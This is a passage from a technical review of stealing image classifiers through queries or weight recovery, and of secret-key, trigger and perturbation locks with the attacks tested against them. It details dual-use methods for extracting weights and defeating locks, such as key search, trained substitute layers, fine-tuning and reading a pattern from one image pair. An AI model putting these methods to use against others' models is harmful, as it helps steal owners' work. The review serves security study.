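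Pre-trained weights cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that copies do much better if they start from such weights, but the weights in their experiments were trained partly on the target's own training data. Most papers don't report enough to check for this. Only 18 of the 47 say whether the copy started from pre-trained weights, and only 7 say whether the target did. In the tests above, changing the starting point and network made a 30-point difference at 1,000 queries, so the effect of an unreported choice like this could easily be larger than the improvement a paper claims for its new method.

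The term "data-free" is also loose. Some authors use it for attacks that involve no real images at any stage, and others for attacks that train the copy on generated images, even if the generator was trained on real ones. This matters because *Attackers Can Do Better* claims that a data-free attack can succeed with 10,000 queries where earlier ones needed millions. The attack's accuracy of 78.51% is close to the 78.72% that an earlier hard-label attack reached with 20 million queries, but it used Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on an enormous number of real pictures. The result shows that a public generator can replace millions of queries for everyday classes such as ships and frogs, but the same may not hold for circuit-board faults or rare diseases, since the generator's training data may include few examples of them.

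All but two of the 47 papers used small, easy datasets (CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits of MNIST or a similar collection of clothing pictures), and none attacked newer designs such as vision transformers. One attack that used random noise in place of images copied digit classifiers but failed on CIFAR-10. The results therefore give little indication of how many queries it would take to copy a current commercial classifier that handles large photographs and thousands of classes.

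The query budgets may be unrealistic too. Most experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and attacks with generated images often used more than 100 queries for every image in the target's training set. *I Stolenly Swear* cites a survey of deployed systems in which the most common answer was that outsiders could not query the model at all. Unlimited access came second, and some systems allowed fewer than 1,000 queries, or even fewer than 100. An attack that needs a million queries is a serious threat to systems with unlimited access but almost no threat to the others, unless the attacker can open many accounts.

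### Recovering the weights themselves

Cryptanalytic extraction uses ideas from attacks on ciphers to try to recover the target's weights from its outputs, rather than training new ones. If it worked on a large classifier, an attacker who could only send queries would obtain those weights, and the copy would make the same mistakes as the target.

The method exploits ReLU, a very common operation between layers that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If an attacker changes the input gradually, the output moves in a straight line until a neuron (one of the units in a layer) switches on or off. The slope then changes, and the size of the change reveals the neuron's weights.

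For example, suppose a network with inputs *x* and *y* contains a neuron that computes max(0, *x* − 2*y* + 1), and the output adds three times this value. When the neuron switches on, the output's slope changes by 3 in the *x* direction and by −6 in the *y* direction. The attacker learns from this that the weights are in the ratio 1 to −2, and can work out the bias from where the slope changes. The factor of 3 does not matter, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias and halving the weight that follows it leaves the output the same. The attacker must still find out on which side of the switching point the neuron is active, a step called sign recovery. This is necessary because other neurons in a larger network contribute to the slope on both sides, so weights of 1 and −2 would produce the same change in slope as weights of −1 and 2. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate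 its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traces modern query-only copying to Carlini and colleagues, who in 2020 recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 weights in less than an hour, using about three million queries. Their method could handle only about three layers. A 2024 paper reported success on a network of 1.2 million weights, but it assumed that the attacker already knew the weights except for their signs.

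Liu and colleagues got further without such help. They used raw scores to recover almost all the weights that mattered in networks with eight hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of eight neurons each. Copying a CIFAR-10 network of this size took about 0.9 billion queries and 19 hours. The few missing weights affected a sizeable share of inputs, so the copy was very precise on only about 74% of the input space. On a network with 16 neurons per layer, small calculation errors built up and stopped the attack at the seventh layer.

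Hard labels make copying more difficult because the attacker cannot measure slopes, but it is still possible to find the boundary between two classes by the halving method and follow it. The boundary is straight except where a neuron switches, where it bends. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used these bends to recover trained networks from labels alone. An earlier demonstration had worked only on a network built for the purpose. Their main advance is a method that recovers signs by comparing the directions of the boundary on either side of each bend, which needs no extra queries. In a separate test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, where they supplied the other information without error, the method recovered 506 of 510 signs correctly.

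In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) extended hard-label attacks to a common kind of convolutional network. Convolutional networks, which include nearly all the classifiers discussed so far, apply the same small grid of weights all over an image. Their attack recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, an early design for reading digits, in under 13 hours. Much of the progress came from faster sorting of the collected points by neuron. Sorting 2,000 points took about a minute, compared with about 847 hours for an earlier method.

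| Attack | What the target returns | What the attacker recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Raw scores | Eight hidden layers of 8 neurons | 0.9 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | Hard labels | Four hidden layers of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | Hard labels | Six hidden layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | Hard labels | The two convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion |

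These networks are much smaller than a ResNet-50, which has more than 25 million weights. The one with four hidden layers has about 13,500 weights and biases, and Ito and colleagues used nearly 400,000 queries for each weight or bias. Their copies agreed with the targets on at least 98% of inputs, but those inputs were random noise, not pictures of digits or clothes. They did not recover neurons that were active on less than 1% of the noise inputs, and some of those neurons might be active more often on real pictures.

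The attacks also depend on conditions that favour the attacker. Liu's and Ito's teams assume that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers, can send any numbers as input, and gets high-precision answers. An ordinary image file stores each colour as one of 256 levels, so a service that accepts only such files would not allow the tiny input changes the attacks need. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the first condition by working out the layers along with the weights, but so far only for networks without convolutional layers.

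Some recent results rely on more than queries. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) gave their program access to the target's internal signals and weights to help with the first stage. They also explain why a copy can make the same predictions with different weights, so high fidelity alone is not evidence that an attacker has recovered the network.

### When copying is cheaper than training

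The price of the queries is the easiest cost to estimate. According to Tramèr and colleagues, in 2016 Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and BigML charged between $0.10 and $5. At Google's minimum price, 10,000 queries cost $5 and 45,000 cost $22.50. Sun and colleagues' estimate for labelling images by hand at the cheapest rate works out at $12 per 1,000 images, 24 times Google's minimum. These prices are old, but they suggest that a classifier's answers can be a very cheap source of labels.

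Getting labels by querying a classifier saves little money if labelling was never the main expense. For 45,000 pictures of everyday objects, the attacker would save about $520 over labelling by hand, but some of the labels would be wrong. The attacker still has to find the pictures, choose a network and its settings, and pay for the training. *I Stolenly Swear* notes that nobody has worked out the full cost of an attack in a way that can be compared with the cost of building the original. For classes that public collections already cover, training one's own classifier is probably as cheap as copying one, and it carries no legal risk.

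Querying a classifier can be far cheaper than labelling images when the labels require an expert. If a specialist charged $1 to read a scan, 45,000 labels would cost $45,000, while 45,000 queries would cost $22.50 at the 2016 price. The attacker would still need many unlabelled scans, because unrelated pictures produced poor copies of the tissue classifier. A rival hospital or medical software company might have enough scans, but a casual thief probably would not. An attacker who wants only some of the classes may need fewer scans, since Okada and colleagues found that copying part of a classifier's abilities gave better results than copying all of them with the same number of queries.

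Attacks that use more queries to make up for missing images soon lose their price advantage. Twenty million queries would cost $10,000, which would pay for more than 800,000 images to be labelled by hand at the cheapest rate. Recovering weights from hard labels costs far more. At the same price per query, Ito and colleagues' smaller networks would cost about $2.7 million each to extract and the larger ones about $53 million, although anyone can train a comparable digit classifier from public data in minutes.

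Queries are free for an attacker who holds a device containing the classifier, so even millions of them may be practical. The owner of a remote service can charge for queries, and can also make copying harder by altering or monitoring the answers. Cost matters less to an attacker who wants to evade a particular spam filter or identity check, because they need to know the weak points of that classifier. A separately trained one may be just as accurate, but it will have different weak points.

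## Does scrambling every image with a secret key protect a stolen classifier?

Scrambling can make a stolen classifier almost useless to a thief who simply runs it, if the owner chooses a suitable kind of scrambling and block size. The published tests do not show that scrambling stops a thief who also has labelled images.

The scheme comes from Tokyo Metropolitan University. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, trained a classifier on images whose pixels they had shuffled with a secret key. MaungMaung and Kiya tested two more kinds of scrambling the following year. (AprilPyone and MaungMaung are forms of the same person's name.) All three kinds had first served as a defence against adversarial images. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reports more than 90% accuracy on both ordinary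 and adversarial images with this defence. Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, trace the idea to earlier methods for scrambling photographs before uploading them, so that an untrusted company could store and compress them without seeing what they showed.

### How the scrambling works

The owner picks a block size M, and a program cuts each image into squares of M by M pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a block holds n = 3M² numbers, which is 12 when M is 2, 48 when M is 4 and 768 when M is 16. The program writes a block's numbers in a row, changes them using the key and puts them back. It changes every block of every image in the same way.

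The owner trains the network only on scrambled images, and an authorised user scrambles each new image with the same key before classifying it. Because the scrambling is always the same, the network can learn what a scrambled dog looks like. The network's structure stays the same, and the scrambling takes almost no time.

Write *x*(*k*) for the *k*-th number in a block and *x*′(*k*) for the *k*-th number after the change. The three kinds of scrambling are:

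- **Pixel shuffling:** *x*′(α(*k*)) = *x*(*k*). The key α is a secret ordering of the positions 1 to n.
- **Negative/positive inversion:** *x*′(*k*) = 255 − *x*(*k*) where β(*k*) is 1, and *x*(*k*) where β(*k*) is 0. The key β is a row of n random bits.
- **Format-preserving encryption:** *x*′(*k*) = Enc(*x*(*k*)) where γ(*k*) is 1, and *x*(*k*) where γ(*k*) is 0. Enc uses a password to turn each number from 0 to 255 into another number from 0 to 999.

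A greyscale block of 2 by 2 pixels might have 10 and 200 in the top row and 60 and 120 in the bottom row, which is 10, 200, 60, 120 when written in a line. The shuffling key 3, 1, 4, 2 sends the first number to third place, the second to first, the third to fourth and the fourth to second, which gives 200, 120, 10, 60. Applied to the original block, the inversion key 1, 0, 0, 1 inverts the first and last numbers, which gives 245, 200, 60, 135. The encryption key 0, 1, 1, 0 encrypts the middle two. If the password turns 200 into 731 and 60 into 48, the result is 10, 731, 48, 120, which the program then scales back to the range the network expects.

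### How many keys there are

A row of n numbers can be shuffled in n! ways (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and a row of n bits has 2^n possible patterns. With M = 2, n is 12, which gives 479,001,600 shuffles (12!) but only 4,096 bit patterns (2^12) for inversion or encryption. With M = 4, n is 48, which gives about 1.2 × 10^61 shuffles (48!) and about 2.8 × 10^14 bit patterns (2^48).

A thief can easily try 4,096 keys. Testing each one on 100 labelled images takes 409,600 classifications, or about eight passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, while the owner made 200 passes to train the network. MaungMaung and Kiya acknowledge that brute force is possible at M = 2 and suggest using larger blocks or combining changes. For example, shuffling and inverting together at M = 4 gives about 3.5 × 10^75 keys.

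### Accuracy with the right key, a wrong key and no key

MaungMaung and Kiya trained a separate network for each kind of scrambling and block size. The unprotected networks reached 95.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.70% on ImageNet. Each wrong-key figure is an average over 1,000 random keys, and all figures are percentages.

| Scrambling | M | CIFAR-10, right key | Wrong key | No key | ImageNet, right key | Wrong key | No key |
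|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 2 | 94.76 | 36.36 | 31.43 | 73.00 | 46.57 | 40.35 |
| Shuffling | 4 | 92.58 | 20.23 | 27.77 | 72.41 | 13.06 | 32.98 |
| Shuffling | 8 | 86.40 | 17.00 | 14.42 | 70.85 | 1.25 | 11.74 |
| Shuffling | 16 | 77.24 | 10.57 | 13.36 | 67.03 | 0.23 | 4.22 |
| Inversion | 2 | 95.32 | 18.44 | 13.91 | 73.04 | 6.53 | 0.98 |
| Inversion | 4 | 93.41 | 12.67 | 12.17 | 72.63 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
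| Inversion | 8 | 91.54 | 71.35 | 79.51 | 71.83 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Inversion | 16 | 92.68 | 88.27 | 89.00 | 70.19 | 0.97 | 5.52 |
| Encryption | 2 | 93.80 | 15.69 | 38.84 | 72.43 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Encryption | 4 | 92.29 | 18.38 | 37.06 | 72.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Encryption | 8 | 92.00 | 47.07 | 37.25 | 71.46 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Encryption | 16 | 91.38 | 72.91 | 29.35 | 69.24 | 2.07 | 0.14 |

With shuffling, the owner has to choose between accuracy and protection. Small blocks reduce the rightful user's accuracy only slightly but leave the thief with a usable classifier, especially on large photographs, where shuffling values within four neighbouring pixels hardly changes the picture. On ImageNet with M = 4, a thief who sends ordinary images gets 32.98% accuracy, which is 330 times chance and much higher than with the average wrong key. Blocks of 16 by 16 bring accuracy with a wrong key close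 to chance, but on CIFAR-10 they lower the rightful user's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

A large key space does not ensure protection. Inversion with M = 16 has 2^768 possible keys, but on CIFAR-10 a random wrong key still gives 88.27% accuracy, so the thief does not need to find the right one. Unscrambled images work just as well, since they are the same as images inverted with a key of all zeros.

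MaungMaung and Kiya do not explain this failure in detail. A likely cause is that a convolutional network, which applies the same small grids of weights across the whole image, cannot easily learn a separate rule for each of the 256 pixel positions in a large block. It may instead learn features that survive random pixel inversion, whatever the key. Inversion did not fail this way on ImageNet. MaungMaung and Kiya attribute this to the larger images, but their ImageNet experiments also used a bigger network with pre-trained weights.

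With a block size of M = 4, combining all three changes locked the classifier most consistently. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.50% with the right key, 10.60% with a wrong key and 13.10% with no key. On ImageNet, it was 71.68%, 0.12% and 0.16% respectively. The protection lowers the rightful user's accuracy by about five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

### Searching for the key one swap at a time

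A thief who has the weights and some labelled images can do better than guess keys at random. MaungMaung and Kiya tested a simple hill-climbing attack. Their program starts with a random key, swaps two of its entries and measures the stolen classifier's accuracy on a batch of labelled images. It keeps the swap if accuracy rises and undoes it otherwise. It tries each pair of entries once, which at M = 4 makes 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 swaps.

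| Scrambling at M = 4 | CIFAR-10 accuracy with the key found | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 25.66% | 10.20% |
| Inversion | 37.44% | 8.78% |
| Encryption | 80.97% | 49.18% |
| Shuffling and inversion | 14.53% | 2.78% |
| Shuffling and encryption | 15.04% | 2.36% |
| All three | 11.00% | 1.47% |

The search nearly broke the encrypted version because the network had learned to ignore half of its input. Encryption maps neighbouring shades to unrelated numbers, so the encrypted values carry almost no useful information, and the network relies on the values that the key leaves alone. The thief only has to find their positions. Each correct swap restores some useful information and raises accuracy a little. MaungMaung and Kiya note that, for the same reason, the password hardly matters.

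With shuffling or inversion, every position still carries information that the network uses. When most of the key is wrong, correcting one entry leaves the image badly garbled, and accuracy may change too little to notice on one batch.

This was a weak search, so its failure is little evidence that the keys are hard to find. Against shuffling it ended at 25.66% accuracy, below the 27.77% that ordinary images get with no key, so a thief could have done better by simply starting from the unshuffled order. The program also made only one pass from one starting key, and it checked only whether each answer was right. Someone who holds the weights can also see the confidences, which change even when the top class stays the same. AprilPyone and Kiya had themselves suggested in 2020 that a thief might use the loss, a measure of error based on those confidences.

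The search was also limited against inversion because it swapped pairs of bits, which never changes how many ones the key contains. It could reach the right key only if its random starting key had the right number of ones, and the chance of that is about one in twelve for a 48-bit key. Flipping single bits would have avoided the problem and needed only 48 trials per pass.

MaungMaung and Kiya's measurements suggest that a better search could succeed. They took the right key at M = 4 and made one small error in it. On CIFAR-10, swapping two entries of the shuffling key lowered accuracy by 1.79 points on average, and flipping one bit of the inversion key lowered it by 9.68. In a good cipher, one wrong bit makes the whole message unreadable, but here a nearly right key works nearly as well as the right one, so a thief can tell when a guess is close.

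### Replacing the key with a trained layer

Rusu, Calian and colleagues at DeepMind found a much stronger method of attack, described in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022). They used it against the shuffling defence against adversarial images, which relies on the same operation as the access scheme. They assumed the attacker had the weights and the training data but not the key.

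The attack puts one new layer in front of the stolen classifier, freezes the classifier's weights and trains the new layer on ordinary images and their true labels, without looking for the key. The layer is linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. It can imitate any shuffle, because a shuffle is a simple case in which each output gives weight 1 to one input and 0 to the rest.

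Training a layer is far more efficient than swapping entries. For a block of 48 numbers, the layer needs at most 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights, and each training step calculates which way to adjust all of them at once, while each trial in the swap search gives only a single yes or no.

Rusu and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 classifier on images shuffled in blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, and it reached 97.03% accuracy with the key. They then used the new layer to design adversarial images, changing each colour value by at most 8 parts in 255. The keyed classifier got all of these images wrong. When they designed the images on other networks instead, the classifier still got at least 21% right, which shows that the new layer had captured what the key did.

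They did not report how accurately the shuffled classifier labels ordinary images through the new layer, which is what matters to a thief who wants free use. They did report this for their own keyed defence, LINAC, which fits a tiny neural network to each picture and passes on that network's internal signals. A linear layer cannot reproduce this process exactly, yet the frozen classifier was 95.35% accurate on test images through a single trained layer, compared with 93.08% with the real key. A thief can use any change to the input that leads the frozen network to the right answers, even if it does not reproduce the scrambling.

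In the same experiments, random LINAC keys gave about 30% accuracy on average, but the best of 100,000 gave 57%. Some of that difference was luck, since the team tested each key on only 100 images. Still, the average understates the risk, because a thief would use the best key found.

Rusu and colleagues trained their layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Anyone with that much labelled data could train their own classifier to about 97% accuracy and would have no reason to steal one. The attack matters for theft only if it also works with a few hundred images, which they did not test. It would probably work with that few against shuffling, because the thief has to learn only around two thousand weights rather than the millions in a whole network.

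### Fine-tuning the stolen network

A thief can also retrain the network without knowing the key. *A Study on Defense Against Adversarial Examples and Unauthorized Access* (Maung Maung, 2022), a doctoral thesis on these schemes, distinguishes two ways to do this. The thief can overwrite the key by training the network on images scrambled with a new one, or remove it by training on ordinary images. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2021) tested removal, and the two papers on scrambled images tested overwriting. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 of classifiers that their owners had locked by shuffling.

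| Attack | M | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting (MaungMaung and Kiya) | 4 | 12.69% | 38.33% | 46.73% | 86.31% |
| Overwriting (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) | 2 | 18.59% | 34.44% | 46.45% | not tested |
| Removal (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2021) | 2 | 33.89% | 70.69% | 78.01% | not tested |

With 1,000 images and the same block size, removing the key gave the thief 32 points more accuracy than overwriting it. A thief has no obvious reason to prefer overwriting, since the network must then learn a second kind of scrambling, and the thief wants to classify ordinary images anyway. The 46.73% that MaungMaung and Kiya report for M = 4 therefore probably understates the accuracy a thief can reach with 1,000 images.

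Overwriting the key by retraining with a new one on only 100 images made the stolen network less accurate. At M = 4, it labelled 27.77% of ordinary images correctly before retraining and 12.69% after. The updates may have been so large that they destroyed what the network knew. Removing the key at M = 2 with 100 images raised accuracy only from 31.43% to 33.89%. In those tests, AprilPyone and Kiya kept the settings from the original training, with a maximum learning rate (the size of each weight update) of 0.2. MaungMaung and Kiya used 0.001 when they adapted a CIFAR-100 classifier to CIFAR-10. A careful thief would try several rates and set some images aside to test which worked best.

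None of these papers gives a from-scratch baseline, but the copying experiments by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber offer a rough comparison. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a small network starting from random weights reached 50.41%, and a ResNet-18 starting from public ImageNet weights reached 82.31%. With 10,000 images, the ResNet-18 reached 92.01%. Those experiments used different training methods and slightly faulty labels, so differences of a few points mean little.

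By that comparison, the overwriting attack gained nothing from the theft. Its 46.73% is no better than a fresh start, and its 86.31% is lower than a thief could get from weights that anyone can download. The removal attack's 78.01% is well above a fresh start, so the stolen weights probably helped, but it is also lower than the public weights would give. A thief with 1,000 labelled pictures of everyday objects would have done better with the public weights than with the stolen file. This doesn't show that the lock is strong, because a better attack on the same file might have scored much higher. The result also may not hold for medical scans or factory parts, for which the public weights are less useful.

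MaungMaung and Kiya's test of adapting a stolen CIFAR-100 classifier to CIFAR-10 has a similar gap, because they do not say how many CIFAR-10 images the thief had. Shuffling, inversion and encryption together cut the thief's accuracy from 90.60% with an unprotected classifier to 71.10%. But if the thief had the whole CIFAR-10 training set, a new network trained on it would have reached 95.45%, and stealing even the unprotected classifier would have been pointless.

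### Scrambling inside the network

Shuffling images in large blocks lowers accuracy, while small blocks allow too few keys. AprilPyone and Kiya's 2021 paper tries to avoid both problems by shuffling feature maps, the grids of numbers passed from one layer of a network to the next. An image has three values per pixel, but a feature map in ResNet-18 has between 64 and 512 values at each position. Even a block of 2 by 2 positions therefore holds at least 256 numbers, which can be ordered in at least 256! ways.

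Five CIFAR-10 networks were trained, each with the shuffle at a different depth. The search column shows what a thief achieved by hill-climbing, and the fine-tuning column shows what a thief achieved by using 1,000 labelled images to remove the key.

| Where the shuffle acts | Possible keys | Right key | Wrong key | No key | Key search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first convolution | 256! | 94.83% | 10.74% | 9.94% | 20.17% | 69.42% |
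| After stage 1 | 256! | 95.38% | 9.64% | 10.08% | 16.35% | 78.54% |
| After stage 2 | 512! | 95.16% | 10.64% | 6.55% | 23.58% | 74.94% |
| After stage 3 | 1,024! | 95.39% | 10.16% | 10.22% | 50.13% | 80.99% |
| After stage 4 | 2,048! | 95.21% | 11.36% | 1.30% | 89.30% | 94.63% |

All five networks stayed within one percentage point of the unprotected classifier's 95.45% accuracy, and none worked with a wrong key or without one. This is a clear improvement on shuffling images, which at M = 4 lowers accuracy by about three points and still leaves a thief with 27.77% accuracy without a key.

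The deepest shuffle was the easiest to defeat, even though it had by far the most possible keys. AprilPyone and Kiya call this interesting but do not explain it, and Maung Maung's thesis only advises owners to use the early layers. The result is probably partly because the only weights after stage 4 are those that turn the features into class scores, so a thief has very little to retrain. Fine-tuning with just 100 images gave 87.43% accuracy.

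The search also had more swaps to try with the larger key, whose 2,048 entries form 2,096,128 pairs, compared with 1,128 for the image key at M = 4. The feature-map search also kept swaps that left accuracy unchanged, so it could continue where the earlier version would have got stuck. The search results are therefore not a fair comparison of the two key schemes.

The accuracy of 1.30% without a key is another sign of weakness. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so this network must be mislabelling classes in a consistent way. If it usually labels cats as dogs, a thief with a few labelled pictures can work out the pattern and correct the labels.

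AprilPyone and Kiya argue that a real thief would not know which feature map the owner had shuffled. But a thief can fine-tune the model without knowing this, and one who takes the program along with the weights can look it up in the code.

Moving the shuffle inside the network also changes who must hold the key. A hospital that scrambles pictures before sending them to a rented server can keep the key to itself, but if the server shuffles the feature maps, its operator needs the key too. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026), a proposal for protecting the privacy of medical images, avoids this by having the hospital run a public ResNet-18 up to its last feature map, shuffle the map's 49 positions, apply a further keyed change to the values at each position, and send out only the result.

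### Vision transformers and changing the key

Kiya, Iijima and colleagues (2022), in *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer*, found a way to change the key without retraining the network. It works for vision transformers, a newer kind of classifier that first cuts the image into square patches. The transformer multiplies each patch's pixel values by a grid of weights to produce a list of numbers called an embedding, then adds another list that marks the patch's position.

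The owner trains the classifier on ordinary images and then rearranges these first weights to match the key. Suppose a patch holds the numbers 3 and 5, and their weights are 2 and 7. The sum is 3 × 2 + 5 × 7 = 41. If the key swaps the two numbers and the owner swaps the two weights, the sum is 5 × 7 + 3 × 2, which is still 41. The key can also invert pixel values. These are usually rescaled to between −1 and 1, so inverting a value only changes its sign, and the owner changes the sign of the matching weights. If the key shuffles whole patches, the owner reorders the position lists to match.

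The locked classifier gives a rightful user exactly the same answers as the original. Kiya, Iijima and colleagues measured 99.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after locking, and 9.06% when ordinary images were sent to the locked version. Changing the key takes no training, so an owner could easily give every customer a different one. But any customer with a key can reverse the rearrangement and keep an unlocked copy.

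The scheme has about 2^8237 possible keys, far more than the 2^128 usually recommended for ciphers. Kiya, Iijima and colleagues tested it with ordinary images and with 100 random keys, and *Block-Wise Encryption for Reliable Vision Transformer models* (2023) reports the same two tests. Neither test involves a thief who examines the weights, which is a serious omission because the locked weights are the ordinary ones reordered, with some signs changed.

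The team built the classifier in the experiment by fine-tuning a public model on CIFAR-10. A thief could download that public model and look for the row of its weights most similar to each row in the stolen file, allowing for a change of sign. If fine-tuning had altered the rows only slightly, the thief could work out the shuffle and the inversions from the matches, and the order of the patches from the position lists. The thief would then have the original classifier without using any labelled images. Whether this works depends on how much the weights changed during fine-tuning, which the team did not report.

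In *An Access Control Method with Secret Key for Semantic Segmentation Models*, Nagamori, Iijima and Kiya (2022) extended the approach to transformers that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pavement. They again report no loss of accuracy with the right key and very poor results without it. MaungMaung and Kiya had warned that scrambling the images for an ordinary convolutional network might not suit such tasks.

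### Scrambling for privacy

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use the same operations to hide what a picture shows rather than to lock a classifier. *Beyond Classification* (2026) examines shuffling, inversion and related changes as ways to protect privacy while a network still learns from the images. *Secure-by-Disguise* (2026) evaluates methods for medical images, including one that multiplies each block by a secret matrix, with its own matrix for each block position. This mixes all the values in a block, whereas a shuffle only moves them. Without added noise the change is still linear, so a trained linear layer for each position could in principle imitate it.

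Strong results for privacy do not carry over to access control, or the reverse, because the two kinds of scheme fail in different ways. A privacy scheme fails if someone can see a patient's scan, even if the classifier remains useless to them. Keeping the scrambled pictures unreadable is not enough for an access scheme, which fails if a thief can still get accurate labels.

Attacks on privacy can still matter to the owner of a classifier, because a server operator who restored a few images well enough could compare them with the scrambled versions and work out the key. *Visual Security Evaluation of Learnable Image Encryption Methods against Ciphertext-only Attacks* (2020) describes an attack that trains a network to restore scrambled images without matching pairs of scrambled and original images. In their overview, Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues rate an early method that combines shuffling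 and inversion as only moderately robust to attacks of this kind.

The overview recommends using a different key for each image to protect against that comparison, and *AI-Driven Secure Data Sharing* (2025) gives each client a separate key. Per-image keys can't be used with a classifier locked by training on scrambled images, because it works only if every image it receives is scrambled in the same way.

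## Can a secret pattern added to the image act as the key?

A secret pattern can protect a classifier from a thief who simply runs the stolen file. In most published tests, accuracy falls steeply on plain images and stays near normal on images that carry the pattern. But a small, fixed pattern is a weak key, because a thief with the weights and some labelled images can find a substitute for it, and anyone who sees one keyed image can copy the pattern. Patterns that change from image to image are harder to copy, but researchers have not yet tried some obvious attacks on them.

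### A module that perturbs each image

Chen and Wu (2018), in *Protect Your Deep Neural Networks from Piracy*, reversed the idea of an adversarial image, so that the classifier fails on the original image and works on a slightly changed one. A rightful user passes each image through a small program that adds the change. According to Lederer and colleagues, this program is meant to run inside a protected chip, while the classifier itself needs no further protection.

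The training has three aims. One part of the loss rewards right answers on changed images, a second penalises answers close to the true class on plain images, and a third keeps the change small. Chen and Wu tried three kinds of module:

- **Fixed:** the owner chooses one pattern in advance, which raises some pixels by a set amount σ, lowers as many by σ and leaves the rest alone.
- **Learned:** training finds the single pattern that works best for all images.
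- **Generator:** a small network computes a different change for each image, working from blocks of 5 by 5 pixels.

They then attacked a classifier of clothing pictures in three ways. The attacker ran the stolen network on plain images, guessed a random pattern with the right σ, or trained a substitute module on pairs of images collected from before and after the real one. The third attack used 10%, 50% or all of the available pairs. Lederer and colleagues report that it restored accuracy to within 5 to 15% of the original, depending on the number of pairs. If those are percentage points, a classifier that is normally 90% accurate would be 75% to 85% accurate for the thief.

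Chen and Wu point out that a gain of one percentage point can count as a breakthrough in this field, so even a small gap matters to a thief who wants to compete on quality. A thief who just wants a free or cheap classifier would probably accept 85% accuracy.

The attack may also need far fewer pairs than they used. For a fixed pattern, one pair is enough, because subtracting the image before the module from the image after it reveals almost the entire pattern. If a pixel's value goes from 120 to 128, for example, the module adds 8 there. One pair also provides many examples of how the generator works, because the generator does the same calculation around every pixel. A pair of clothing pictures, at 28 by 28 pixels, contains 784 examples of that calculation.

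### Locking by backdoor training

Most later schemes borrow from backdoor attacks. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with the training images so that the network classifies normally unless an image contains a trigger, such as a small coloured square, in which case it gives an answer the attacker chose. To make a backdoor lock, the owner instead trains the network on images that have the trigger and true labels, and on plain images that have wrong labels, so that it learns to classify correctly only when the trigger is present.

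M-LOCK, by Ren and colleagues, is an early example. Xue and colleagues describe its trigger as a token that the user adds to the input. *IDEA* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists SSAT and SecureNet as schemes that train in the same way. The related scheme DSN pastes a black-and-white pattern onto the image.

The choice of wrong labels affects how secure the lock is. SSAT gives every image without the trigger the label after the true one, so class 3 becomes class 4. When Xu and colleagues rebuilt the scheme on CIFAR-10, it reached 93.53% accuracy with the trigger and 0.60% without it. Accuracy without the trigger is far below chance because the network almost always gives the shifted label, so a thief can undo the shift by subtracting one from each answer.

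The number of mislabelled plain images matters too. Gao and colleagues tested several triggers on photographs of pets. They put the trigger on 95% of the training images and gave the other 5% wrong labels. A 5-by-5-pixel patch didn't lock the network at all, since accuracy was 92.64% both with and without it. With a 50-by-50-pixel patch, accuracy on plain images was still 90.52%. A faint picture of Hello Kitty spread over the whole image worked much better, cutting accuracy on plain images to 5.42%.

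### A trigger that comes from a chip

Yang and colleagues, who derive their trigger from an authorised chip, did get a small patch to lock a network. Their training set contains both triggered images with true labels and plain images with labels picked at random from the wrong classes. For a batch of N images, the loss is:

loss = (1/N) × (total error on triggered images + λ × total error on plain images)

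The error on one image is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the network's confidence in the image's assigned label. Suppose a batch contains a cat image with the trigger, labelled "cat", and a plain cat image, labelled "truck", and the network gives these labels confidences of 0.9 and 0.1. The errors are 0.105 and 2.303. If λ is 2, the loss is (0.105 + 2 × 2.303)/2, or about 2.36. A larger λ trains the network more strongly to ignore the content of plain images.

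On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 94.13% accuracy with the trigger and 6.02% without it, compared with 94.23% for an unprotected network. The protection was weaker on CIFAR-100. Accuracy with the trigger was 69.90%, down from 76.35% for an unprotected network, and accuracy without it was still 13.74%, almost 14 times chance.

Random wrong labels avoid SSAT's simple shift but may reveal the right answer in another way. The owner never labels a plain cat "cat", so over many plain cats the network minimises its loss by giving "cat" a confidence of zero and each of the other nine classes about 0.11. A thief who can see the confidences could then choose the class with the lowest one. The accuracy of 6.02% is weak evidence of this, because it is below the 10% expected by chance. In another version, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for every right answer on a plain image, and accuracy fell below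 1%, which is possible only if the network responds to the true class and avoids it.

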